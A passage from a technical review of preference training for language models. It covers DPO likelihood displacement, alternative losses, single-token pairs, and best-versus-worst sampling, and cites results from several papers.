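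Two identical answers score exactly zero, which is not the maximum. If $S_l = S_w + d$, the score is $\langle S_w, d\rangle$, so it depends on what the edit added or removed. Hidden embeddings of different answers nearly always have a positive inner product (over 99% of the time for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so the score tends to be high when the rejected answer is longer and low when the chosen answer is longer. By this measure, a correction that adds a missing step is safer than one that cuts a paragraph.

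To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took 512 pairs at each of five points from the lowest score to the highest, and trained a separate model on each set. The results matched the ranking exactly: training on sets with higher scores made the chosen answers less likely, and training on the lowest-scoring sets made them more likely. When they repeated the test with length-adjusted edit distance, they found no such pattern, and the chosen answers became more likely in almost every set.

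Their most worrying result is that DPO training meant only to make models refuse unsafe prompts made them refuse less often. They sampled two answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each unsafe prompt, had a judge model label each answer as a refusal or not, and marked refusals as chosen. A reward model broke ties. After DPO on these pairs, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Results on held-out prompts were similar.

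The models already refused most of the prompts, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. DPO made both less likely, and some of the lost probability went to answers that complied. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding an SFT term to the loss also raised it, but by less. The two answers in each pair were separate samples, not edits of one another, so best-versus-worst sampling can cause the same problem if its best and worst answers are both refusals.

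### Do close edits cause displacement?

Both papers attribute displacement to similarity between the two answers, but they disagree about how to measure that similarity and how it causes displacement. *Smaug* points to small edit distance and to the words the answers share after an edit. Razin and colleagues found that edit distance did not predict displacement in their datasets, and that displacement occurs even when the answers share no words.

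This doesn't show that one-word edits are safe. The answers in UltraFeedback come from separate models, so few of the pairs are edits. The pairs with the smallest edit distances also include some that the model can't learn from, such as one quoted in *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) in which the chosen and rejected answers are both "Female."

The CLAIR experiments offer some indirect evidence. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked the implicit rewards of held-out pairs during DPO on CLAIR's revisions and on three datasets without edits. In all four cases, the rewards were high in the first steps and low for the rest of training. If closeness were the main cause, CLAIR should have differed from the other three. But CLAIR's edits are large, so this is weak evidence about pairs that differ by one word in a long answer.

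Later work hasn't settled why displacement happens. Yang and colleagues attribute it to similarity in meaning. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, attribute it to the loss, which can keep falling as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, whatever happens to the chosen one. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points to spillover between training examples. One DPO step on a single pair raised the chosen answer's probability as intended, but it also changed the probabilities of other answers with similar meanings, so updates from many pairs can interfere. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) cites both *Smaug* and Razin and colleagues for the claim that displacement is related to similarity "under model-dependent measures", although edit distance doesn't depend on a model.

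On present evidence, edit distance is a poor general warning sign and CHES is a better one. But the shared-ending effect appeared in the GPT-2 experiment, and two long answers that differ only by a small, early correction are the sort of pair that would produce it. A decisive test would vary edit size while keeping embedding similarity constant.

### Changing the loss

Several remedies keep the pairs but change the loss. The ordinary DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers.

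**DPO-Positive**, from *Smaug*, adds a penalty when the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_w - r_l - \lambda \max(0, -r_w)\big)$$

While $r_w$ is positive, this is ordinary DPO. Cho and colleagues object that a large enough fall in the rejected answer's probability can still outweigh the penalty. In practice, when Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on Reddit summaries, DPO-Positive did raise the chosen answers' log-probability, while plain DPO lowered it. (The usual abbreviation is DPOP, which *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses for a different method.)

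**Bounded DPO**, proposed by Cho and colleagues, limits how much training can lower the loss by suppressing the rejected answer. It replaces that answer's probability in the loss with a mixture, $\lambda\pi_\theta + (1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which can't fall to zero. For a single pair, if every training step lowers the loss, the chosen answer keeps at least $1-\lambda$ of its original probability.

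**DPO-Shift** reduces the weight of the rejected answer by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_w - f\, r_l\big)$$

Yang and colleagues show that this helps the chosen answer when the two gradients point in similar directions, which was true of 71.4% of the UltraFeedback test pairs they checked. A lower $f$ protects the chosen answer more but leaves a smaller margin between the two answers, so they recommend a value close to 1. They also tried steadily raising or lowering $f$ during training.

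**Anchored preference optimisation (APO)**, which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues developed alongside CLAIR, makes the developer decide which way the chosen answer should move. It has two main versions:

$$\text{APO-zero:}\quad -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l)$$

$$\text{APO-down:}\quad \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Both effects are strongest at the start of training and fade as the implicit rewards move away from zero. APO-down lowers both probabilities, but lowers the rejected answer's more. APO-zero is the better choice when the chosen answers are better than what the model already writes, as with revisions by a stronger model. If they are worse, as in public datasets full of weaker models' answers, APO-down is the better choice.

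The two states from the earlier worked example, with $\beta = 0.1$, show how the losses differ. In one, the log-ratios are +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. In the other, they are −1 and −6. The settings are illustrative, and values are comparable only within a row:

| Loss | Chosen up, rejected down | Both down |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.47 | 0.69 |
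| Bounded DPO, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.9$ | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| APO-zero | −0.124 | −0.121 |
| APO-down | −0.073 | −0.147 |

The DPO loss is the same in both states, so training to lower it favours neither. The APO-down loss is lower in the second state. The DPO-Shift and APO-zero losses are slightly lower in the first, and the DPO-Positive and Bounded DPO losses are much lower there. The numbers also illustrate Cho and colleagues' objection to DPO-Positive. If the rejected answer's log-ratio in the second state falls from −6 to −11, the DPO-Positive loss returns to 0.47, although the chosen answer is no more likely than before.

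A simpler and common remedy is to add an SFT term, $-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, which directly rewards the chosen answer. But $\alpha$ is hard to set, because DPO's push on the chosen answer fades as the margin grows while the SFT term's push stays constant. Cho and colleagues point out that with the common values $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the SFT term is at least ten times as strong from the start. The developers of TeleChat2, a Chinese family of models, used $\alpha = 0.2$ and found the term crucial (*Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1*, 2025). But in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026), adding an SFT term roughly halved the scores of a Llama-3-8B model trained on UltraFeedback, from 9.37 to 4.25 on one measure and from 16.77 to 8.45 on another.

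### Training only on the words that differ

If shared words cause the problem, the developer could leave them out of the loss. Leaving out the shared beginning has no effect in ordinary DPO, because its terms already cancel. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) nevertheless describes doing this to help the model focus on where two reasoning paths diverge. It could matter in versions of the loss that average over tokens, where the shared terms may not cancel if the two answers have different lengths.

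Shared words after the first difference don't cancel exactly, so masking them changes the training. The TeleChat2 developers masked the tokens that end each answer, as Meta had done for Llama 3, because DPO would otherwise push the probability of the same tokens both up and down. A gentler option is to give extra weight to the words that differ, which *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) finds by edit distance.

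Ignoring shared words entirely during training may make the model worse. *TD-DPO* (2026), which trains models to be less sycophantic in conversations about autism therapy, tested this by giving shared tokens a weight of zero. The score on its sycophancy benchmark fell from 92.31 to 87.91, and the model's answers became longer and more repetitive. *TD-DPO* explains this by saying that shared words anchor the model in the context.

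Another option is to cut both answers off before their shared ending. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) suggests moving everything before the mistake into the prompt, so that the chosen answer is only the corrected passage and the rejected answer is only the faulty one. The paper gives the DPO formula for this but leaves the comparison with its own loss to future work.

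Microsoft took the idea to its limit with Phi-4, training on pairs in which each answer is a single token. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) calls the method Pivotal Token Search. It needs questions with checkable answers, and works like this:

1. Take a complete solution and estimate the chance of success at various points, by sampling many continuations from each point and checking how many end in the right answer.
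2. Keep splitting the solution into smaller segments wherever that chance changes sharply, until the change comes down to one token.
3. Make everything before that token the prompt. The chosen answer is a token that raises the chance of success, and the rejected answer is one that lowers it.

Microsoft used only questions that the model got right between 20% and 80% of the time, since very easy and very hard questions rarely have such turning points. Many of the rejected tokens weren't mistakes. In one algebra problem, the model could validly cross-multiply or multiply both sides by each denominator in turn, but it was more likely to finish correctly when it cross-multiplied.

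The report's argument against full-length pairs is that a correct solution can contain bad choices. In one example, GPT-4o's solution included a token that had a probability of only 0.12 and sharply reduced its chance of success. If that solution were the chosen answer, DPO would strongly increase the token's probability because it was so low.

Microsoft trained Phi-4 on about 250,000 single-token pairs, then on about 850,000 full-length pairs ranked mainly by GPT-4o. It also tested each stage without the other:

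| Benchmark | SFT only | Single-token pairs | Full-length pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
| ArenaHard (chat, with a GPT-4 judge) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |

Single-token pairs did better on mathematics and reading, and full-length pairs did better on chat. The prompts and the number of pairs also differed, so length alone may not explain the gaps. Single-token pairs have no shared ending to lose probability, but they can still cause displacement, as they did when OLMo-1B learned to say "Yes" instead of "No".

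### When a falling probability does no harm

The chosen answer is one exact string of words, and a developer rarely needs the model to reproduce it. In the Paris restaurant example, the revision could become much less likely without harm if the lost probability went to other answers that count three restaurants, but it would be a failure if the probability went to answers that count two or four.

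A fall in the chosen answer's probability is desirable when the model already writes better answers than the chosen one, which is the case APO-down is for. A higher probability for the chosen answer also doesn't guarantee a better model. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that performance during training often peaked when these probabilities were at intermediate values, not when the chosen answers were most likely and the rejected ones least likely. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, given how well DPO works there.

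The danger is greatest when most of the alternatives to the chosen answer are bad. If the model should refuse, nearly any other response is a failure, and if a calculation has one right result, nearly any other number is wrong. A developer can't tell from a fall in the chosen answer's log-probability whether the change is harmful, so they have to sample answers from the trained model and check what has replaced it.

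## Pairing the best of many sampled answers with the worst

Best-versus-worst sampling doesn't need a reviser. A model's answers to the same prompt vary in quality, so a judge that can score them is enough to create preference pairs.

### The procedure

For each prompt $x$, the developer does the following:

1. Sample $n$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ from the model that is about to be trained, with enough randomness that they differ.
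2. Have the judge give each answer a score $r(x, y_i)$.
3. Mark the highest-scoring answer chosen and the lowest-scoring one rejected:

$$y_w = \arg\max_i\, r(x, y_i), \qquad y_l = \arg\min_i\, r(x, y_i)$$

4. Drop the pair if the two scores are too close.

An early version appeared in *West-of-N* (2024), which used the best and worst of 64 answers to train reward models. Developers still use the method for DPO in late 2026. For LLM-jp-4, a family of Japanese and English models, the developers sampled four answers per prompt and had another model score their helpfulness from 1 to 10. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), they kept a pair only if the best answer scored above 6 and beat the worst by at least 2 points. They also dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This left about 155,000 pairs for the smaller of two models.

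In *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used best-versus-worst pairs to train models that rewrite self-blaming explanations of bad events. They required the two answers' scores to differ by at least 0.5 on a five-point scale and removed near-duplicates.

Extra filters can also do harm by adding superficial cues. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes selecting pairs from four answers and requiring the chosen answer to be longer than the rejected one. Length then predicts the label in every pair, even if the judge has no preference for longer answers.

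### Variants

Some developers pair the best answer with something other than the worst. *Dr. SoW* (2024) pairs the best of 32 answers with a random one of the others, after a length filter, partly to get more varied rejected answers. Another option is to pair the best with every other answer, which gives $n-1$ pairs per prompt. A third is to keep every pair, from anywhere in the ranking, whose scores differ by more than a threshold.

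When answers are either right or wrong, they don't need to be ranked. *Q-Reflector* (2026) trains a model to judge whether an action on a computer screen worked. It samples five responses and pairs those that reach the correct verdict with those that reach the wrong one. A correct verdict can come with a bad explanation, and DPO then rewards the explanation too.

The answers can also come from a pool of models. UltraFeedback has four answers per prompt, and the pool in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) had 19 outside models plus the developers' own checkpoints. Answers from a pool vary more in quality, but the best and worst will often come from models with different writing styles.

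Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, compared several rules using 16 answers per prompt from a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B. They used two sets of prompts, one from Anthropic's helpfulness data and one from WebGPT, a question-answering dataset. GPT-4 judged the results, with marks out of 10 on MT-Bench and win rates against an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval. For the threshold rule, the table shows the settings that gave roughly as many pairs as the other rules:

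| Training data | MT-Bench, Anthropic | AlpacaEval, Anthropic | MT-Bench, WebGPT | AlpacaEval, WebGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.12 | 60.2% | 5.12 | 60.2% |
| Best against worst | 5.34 | 72.5% | 5.24 | 69.2% |
| Best against random | 5.07 | 70.0% | 5.04 | 69.9% |
| All pairs above a gap | 5.44 | 73.8% | 5.24 | 72.3% |
| SFT on the best answer | 4.84 | 60.2% | 5.15 | 68.2% |

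Khaki and colleagues conclude that best-versus-worst beats best-versus-random, because a random rejected answer may be a good one. Pan and colleagues cite the same results as showing that the two rules perform similarly. The AlpacaEval figures have standard errors of about 2.6 points, which are too large to show which rule is better. Best-versus-worst scores higher on MT-Bench for both sets of prompts, but MT-Bench has only 80 questions.

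### What the number of samples does

If the judge's scores for one prompt follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between the best and worst answers is about 1.1 standard deviations for two samples, 2.3 for five, 3.1 for ten and 5.0 for a hundred. The first few samples therefore widen the gap most. Going from two to five doubles it, while going from ten to a hundred adds less than two standard deviations.

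The best and worst answers contribute equally to the gap. The best of five answers is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the worst is 1.2 below it. With a hundred answers, both figures rise to 2.5. Pairing the best of five with one of the other four at random gives an expected gap of about 1.5 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 when it is paired with the worst.

Drawing more samples also raises the chance of getting a rare good answer, but only if the model sometimes writes one. If the model writes an excellent answer 1% of the time, a batch of five contains at least one about 5% of the time, and a batch of a hundred does about 63% of the time.

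The effect on training is easier to see with a formula from *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024). Let $Q(y)$ be the fraction of the model's answers that score lower than $y$. The distribution of the best of $n$ is

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = n\, Q(y)^{n-1}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

By symmetry, the distribution of the worst has $1 - Q(y)$ in place of $Q(y)$. Putting both into the formula that Pan and colleagues derived for the model that minimises the DPO loss gives

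$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{Q(y)}{1-Q(y)}\right)^{(n-1)/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Only the ratio $(n-1)/\beta$ matters, so going from 5 samples to 17 has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by four. The pull towards high scores is also very strong. With $n = 5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that beats 60% of the others gains a factor of about 11 million over a median one. Real training stops long before that point, and the formula treats the two answers as independent draws, which the best and worst of one batch are not. But it does show that nothing in the loss limits the model to answers that are only somewhat better.

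### How selection picks up the judge's bias

The pull is towards whatever the judge scores highly, and judges have measurable biases, such as a taste for long answers. Suppose that the score is

$$S = q + b\,c$$

where $q$ is the answer's quality, $c$ is a cue such as length, and $b$ is the weight that the judge gives to the cue. Let $q$ and $c$ be independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. Write $d_n$ for the expected gap in standard deviations given above (1.1 for two samples, 2.3 for five).

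The score has variance $1 + b^2$, so the expected gap in score is $d_n\sqrt{1+b^2}$. For each extra point of score, an answer has on average $b/(1+b^2)$ more of the cue. Multiplying the two gives the expected difference in the cue between the chosen and rejected answers:

$$\text{cue gap} = \frac{b}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}\; d_n, \qquad \text{quality gap} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}\; d_n$$

With $b = 0.5$, a judge that cares half as much about the cue as about quality, the figures are:

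| Samples | Quality gap | Cue gap | Pairs in which the chosen answer has more of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 65% |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 78% |
| 10 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 85% |
| 100 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 96% |

Sampling more answers widens the gaps in quality and in the superficial cue between the best and worst answers by the same proportion, so the pairs don't become more biased on average. But the cue does become more consistent. With two samples, it favors the worse answer in about a third of the pairs, while with a hundred it almost never does, so a model could satisfy nearly every pair by learning the cue alone.

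More samples also make the labels more accurate, though going beyond five adds little. In the same example, the chosen answer is the worse one in about 15% of pairs drawn from two samples and about 1% of pairs drawn from five.

The problem is worse for prompts where the model's answers are all about equally good. If the standard deviations of quality and the cue are $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_c$, the cue gap is $b\,\sigma_c^2/\sigma_q^2$ times the quality gap. Cutting $\sigma_q$ to a third of its value in the example above raises the cue gap from 0.5 to 4.5 times the quality gap. A minimum score gap doesn't reliably remove such pairs, since a big difference in length can produce a big difference in score. The length filter used for LLM-jp-4 at least deals with one cue directly.

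Zhou and colleagues tested whether their model had merely learned the judge's preferences. A domain expert compared 100 pairs of outputs from before and after DPO, without knowing which was which or seeing the scoring rules, and preferred the DPO output in 84 of them.

### When more samples make the model worse

Developers commonly sample about five answers per prompt. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that sampling 50 or 200 doesn't improve training, even though the best answer in a larger batch is better.

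They trained four models on prompts from UltraFeedback, with a reward model called ArmoRM as the judge. Two were instruction-tuned models released by their developers, and two were base models that Xiao and colleagues had first fine-tuned on chat data. The test was AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 questions. Its length-controlled win rate adjusts for the tendency of judges to favour longer answers. With small batches, best-versus-worst sampling worked well:

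| Model | Before DPO | 2 samples | 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.5% | 10.7% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 6.9% | 15.1% | 16.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 31.9% | 45.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 17.6% | 22.0% | 31.0% |

The gains stopped with larger batches of samples. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the win rate was 46.9% with 20 samples, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. Mistral-7B-Instruct improved slightly before declining, the Mistral base model also declined, and the Llama base model fluctuated without improving.

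To find out why, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 answers per prompt and computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores. They picked seven answers: the best, the worst, and those closest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$. Seven answers make 21 pairs, so they built 21 datasets and trained each of the four models on every dataset, for a total of 84 runs. No run left a model worse than it was before DPO.

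The best results usually came from choosing the answer at $\mu+2\sigma$ and rejecting the one at $\mu-2\sigma$. A smaller set of runs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 400 samples per prompt, shows the same pattern. The figures are length-controlled win rates:

| Rejected answer | Chosen: best of 400 | Chosen: $\mu+2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of 400 | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
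| $\mu-\sigma$ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| $\mu$ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | 28.4% | – |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that rejecting the answer at $\mu-2\sigma$ is crucial, but their own results appear to support a looser conclusion. When the best answer is the chosen one, rejecting any answer from $\mu-2\sigma$ up to the mean gives nearly the same result, and going to either extreme gives a worse one.

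The win rate drops surprisingly sharply when the rejected answer comes from the very bottom of the score range. Moving the rejected answer from the mean to $\mu-2\sigma$ changed the win rate by less than a point, but moving it from there to the worst of 400 answers lowered it by seven points. If the scores were normally distributed, that worst answer would be about three standard deviations below the mean, only about one further down than $\mu-2\sigma$.

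Their explanation is that the training signal fades when the gap is very large, because the logistic function in the loss flattens out. But this mistakenly puts the reward model's scores into the loss, which contains only implicit rewards. Those start at zero however far apart the scores are. Their other suggestion, that the model overfits to outliers, is more convincing. The worst of several hundred answers may well be garbled or off-topic. A model can easily learn to avoid such answers, but it gains little because it rarely produces them. The training losses are consistent with this explanation, since they were lowest for best-versus-worst pairs, although the resulting models were not the best.

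Xiao and colleagues also tried rejecting answers at $\mu-3\sigma$ and $\mu-4\sigma$, and got about the same result as with the worst answer. This was almost inevitable, because in a batch of 200 the answer nearest to $\mu-3\sigma$ is usually the worst one.

For practical use, they propose a simpler rule that takes the best of all $n$ answers as chosen and the worst of five random answers as rejected. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$, though for normally distributed scores it is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. The difference probably doesn't matter, because results in the middle of the table vary little. Under this rule, all four models improved steadily as $n$ rose from 5 to 200, except that Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped slightly between 100 and 200.

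With 400 samples, rejecting the answer at $\mu-2\sigma$ instead of the worst one raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 42.0% to 49.1%. Ordinary best-versus-worst sampling with five answers had already reached 45.2%, so 80 times as much sampling added only about four points. An earlier five-sample DPO run by another group, which Xiao and colleagues quote for comparison, scored 48.2%.

### Whether the chosen or the rejected answer matters more

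In the rule that Xiao and colleagues propose, only the chosen answer improves as $n$ grows. Pan and colleagues argue that this is where most of the benefit lies, and part of their case is a theorem about coverage. Let $y_h$ be an excellent answer to prompt $x$. If $y_h$ can't appear in the preference data, a step of DPO leaves its probability unchanged:

$$\pi_{\theta_{t+1}}(y_h \mid x) = \pi_{\theta_t}(y_h \mid x) \quad \text{if } y_h \text{ is outside the support of the data}$$

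If $y_h$ can appear, its probability rises only when the current model underestimates how often it would win a comparison.

The first part can't be literally true of a language model. The proof treats the log-ratio of every answer as a separate number that training can adjust without changing the others. In a real network all answers share the same weights, which is why likelihood displacement can shift probability to answers that appear in no pair. If the theorem held exactly, DPO couldn't teach a model anything about prompts outside the training set. Still, no pair directly trains the model towards an answer that isn't in the data, so a developer who wants excellent answers should make sure the data includes some.

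The experiments are stronger evidence. Pan and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter model that had been through SFT only. For each prompt they gathered five answers from public datasets and other models, and ranked them with a reward model from best to worst. They then held one side of the pair fixed and varied the other. On about 42,000 UltraFeedback prompts, the results on AlpacaEval 2 were as follows, where higher (less negative) scores are better and the starting model's win rate was 12.7%:

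| Chosen / rejected | Average score, chosen | Average score, rejected | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best / worst | −0.9 | −8.5 | 36.5% |
| Best / low | −0.9 | −4.9 | 34.5% |
| Best / medium | −0.9 | −4.2 | 34.2% |
| Best / high | −0.9 | −3.2 | 33.6% |
| High / worst | −3.2 | −8.5 | 30.9% |
| Medium / worst | −4.2 | −8.5 | 26.7% |
| Low / worst | −4.9 | −8.5 | 25.8% |

Improving the chosen answer from "low" to "best" raised its score by 4.0 and the win rate by 10.7 points. Worsening the rejected answer from "high" to "worst" lowered its score by 5.3 and added only 2.9 points to the win rate. Per unit of score, improving the chosen answer raised the win rate about five times as much as worsening the rejected one. Best/high pairs also had a win rate almost eight points higher than low/worst pairs, despite a narrower score gap (2.3 against 3.6).

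Pan and colleagues say that the rejected answer's quality has no consistent effect, but in this table each step down in that quality brings a small improvement. On their other set of prompts, from Open Assistant 2, the worst rejected answers also gave the highest win rate, 20.9%, but the order of the other three was reversed, with 19.6% for "high" rejected answers, 19.3% for "medium" and 19.2% for "low".

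A second experiment changed only the rejected answers. Widening the average gap between chosen and rejected answers from 1.9 to 3.5 raised the win rate from 31.6% to 33.0%. With a lower-quality set of chosen answers, widening the gap from 1.3 to 4.5 raised the win rate from 28.4% to 29.2%.

If the chosen answers are fixed and good, and the rejected ones are freshly sampled from the model as it trains, DPO is approximately SFT on the chosen answers with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The proof of this assumes a small $\beta$. In practice, DPO of this kind reached 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for plain SFT on the same chosen answers.

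That equivalence does not hold when the chosen answers are the model's own. In the experiment by Khaki and colleagues on Anthropic's prompts, SFT on the best of 16 answers left the AlpacaEval win rate unchanged at 60.2%, while pairing the same answers with the worst ones raised it to 72.5%. Zhou and colleagues also found that SFT on their chosen answers gave much smaller gains than DPO and made the rewritten explanations less coherent. A model can learn something new by imitating another model's answer, but it could already write the best of its own samples, so more of the improvement has to come from the contrast with the rejected answer.

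### Wide gaps and narrow ones

The chosen and rejected answers clearly need to differ somewhat in quality. In the runs by Xiao and colleagues, pairing the best answer with one at $\mu+2\sigma$ produced the weakest model in the table, even though the chosen answers were the best available. While developing Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues tried to update the OLMo 2 preference data by using better models to write the answers, but saw no improvement. They think the new models were all so good that the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed. Pairs built to restore the contrast did significantly better than the old data.

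Beyond that minimum, widening the gap seems to help little. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) tested this for Direct Nash Optimization, a relative of DPO in which a stronger teacher model supplies some of the chosen answers. Raising the minimum score gap from one point to five cut the data from 148,764 pairs to 1,815, but the win rate against GPT-4o stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%, with the highest figure at a gap of three. The larger gaps also changed how many chosen answers came from the teacher, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the gap. Still, it does suggest that a developer can discard many narrow pairs with little effect on the win rate.

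The two main studies appear to disagree about rejecting the worst answer sampled, which gave Pan and colleagues their best result and Xiao and colleagues one of their poorer ones. But Pan and colleagues rejected the worst of five answers, which is usually just a weak answer, while Xiao and colleagues rejected the worst of 200 or 400. Both sets of results are compatible with taking the best answer from as large a batch as is practical and rejecting an ordinary bad one.

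The case for narrow gaps is that a model also has to learn fine distinctions, which extreme pairs don't teach. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, use both kinds of pair in turn. A model solves each maths problem with eight strategies, and the first stage of training pairs the best solution with each of the other seven, teaching the model which strategy to pick. The second stage compares solutions that use the same strategy, and a quarter of its pairs are chosen to have gaps below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Together, the two stages raised accuracy on maths benchmarks by up to 6.6 points.

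Most of the second-stage pairs, however, are corrections. The model repairs a flawed solution while keeping its strategy, and the repaired version becomes the chosen answer. If the pair were two separate samples, such a small difference in quality would be mixed in with all their incidental differences.

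## What direct comparisons of the two methods found

In the most direct comparison so far, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained the same model either on pairs of an answer and its corrected version or on pairs of the model's own sampled answers. The corrected pairs gave better results with APO-zero, the loss that raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, but not with plain DPO. Each sampled pair came from only two answers, so the experiment doesn't show how correction compares with choosing the best and worst of a larger batch.

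### The CLAIR experiment

The comparison used the four datasets whose answers had already been compared for similarity. All four were built on the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts: GPT-4 Turbo's edits, pairs of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers, pairs of other models' answers, and new GPT-4 Turbo answers paired with Llama's. GPT-4 Turbo judged Llama's two answers on the same qualities that the reviser had to improve.

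They trained Llama on each dataset with five losses: DPO, APO-zero, APO-down, SFT on the chosen answers alone, and a paired version of Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO). APO-down lowers the probability of both answers, but lowers the rejected one's more. Paired KTO pushes the chosen answer's implicit reward above a moving threshold and the rejected one's below it. Each of the 20 runs lasted 18 epochs (passes through the data) with $\beta = 0.1$, and they tested the model after every epoch.

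The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, drawn from 16 older benchmarks. GPT-3.5 Turbo checks whether the model's answer matches the known one. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used the June and August 2024 versions, which have different questions. Llama scored 41.45 on the first and 40.5 on the second before training. The table shows how many points the best of the 18 checkpoints gained, with June first and August second:

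| Loss | Edits | Own samples, judged | Other models, judged | Fresh GPT-4 Turbo answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.55 / 5.05 | 4.00 / 5.20 | 1.10 / 4.30 | −5.00 / −3.10 |
| KTO, paired | 2.15 / 4.65 | 2.45 / 5.05 | −1.00 / 4.05 | −1.20 / 2.25 |
| SFT | 0.95 / 2.70 | 0.65 / 4.20 | −1.95 / 2.85 | 2.45 / 5.05 |
| APO-zero | 7.65 / 5.95 | 4.65 / 5.35 | 0.80 / 4.65 | −1.70 / −4.85 |
| APO-down | −1.05 / −1.20 | 3.65 / 4.25 | 2.70 / 4.80 | −6.50 / 1.65 |

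(One published figure must be wrong. The best checkpoint for SFT on other models' answers can't have gained −1.95 in June if the average checkpoint gained −1.63, as the same table has it.)

Training on edits with APO-zero raised Llama's score by 7.65 points, 3 points more than judged samples achieved with any loss. This closed 45% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4 Turbo. On the August questions, the lead over judged samples shrank to 0.6 points.

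With plain DPO, edits did much worse than judged samples on the June questions and about as well on the August questions. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to the fall in the chosen answers' probability, which makes DPO behave much like APO-down after the first few steps. Training on the edits with APO-down itself lowered scores on both sets of questions. The choice of loss mattered less for judged samples, whose chosen answers were only slightly better than what Llama usually wrote. This experiment therefore gives developers who plan to use plain DPO no reason to pay for edits.

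SFT on the fresh GPT-4 Turbo answers raised the June score by 2.45 points, so they were good enough to learn from. DPO on the same answers, each paired with Llama's own, lowered it by 5.00, so the harm must have come from the contrast between the paired answers. With the revised answers, SFT raised the score by only 0.95 points, while APO-zero raised it by 7.65. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that a major reason edits work is that the two answers in each pair are similar.

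Pan and colleagues offer a rival explanation, that more contrast between the answers helps mostly because the chosen answer tends to be better when the contrast is greater. This could explain why edits beat judged samples, but not why the fresh answers failed, unless those were worse than the revisions. Pan and colleagues also use "contrast" to mean a wide gap in quality, whereas D'Oosterlinck and colleagues use it to mean a difference with little irrelevant material in it.

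Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, saw a similar failure when they always chose Gemma-2-9B's answer over Mistral-7B's. DPO on these pairs lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's raw win rate on AlpacaEval from 10.4% to 9.0%, and the model began to use more emojis and bold text, like the chosen answers. But Olmo 3's developers had good results from choosing a large model's answer over a small one's. Unlike GPT-4 Turbo and Llama, or Gemma and Mistral, their two models belonged to the same family and presumably wrote in much the same style.

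### How much of the lead comes from editing
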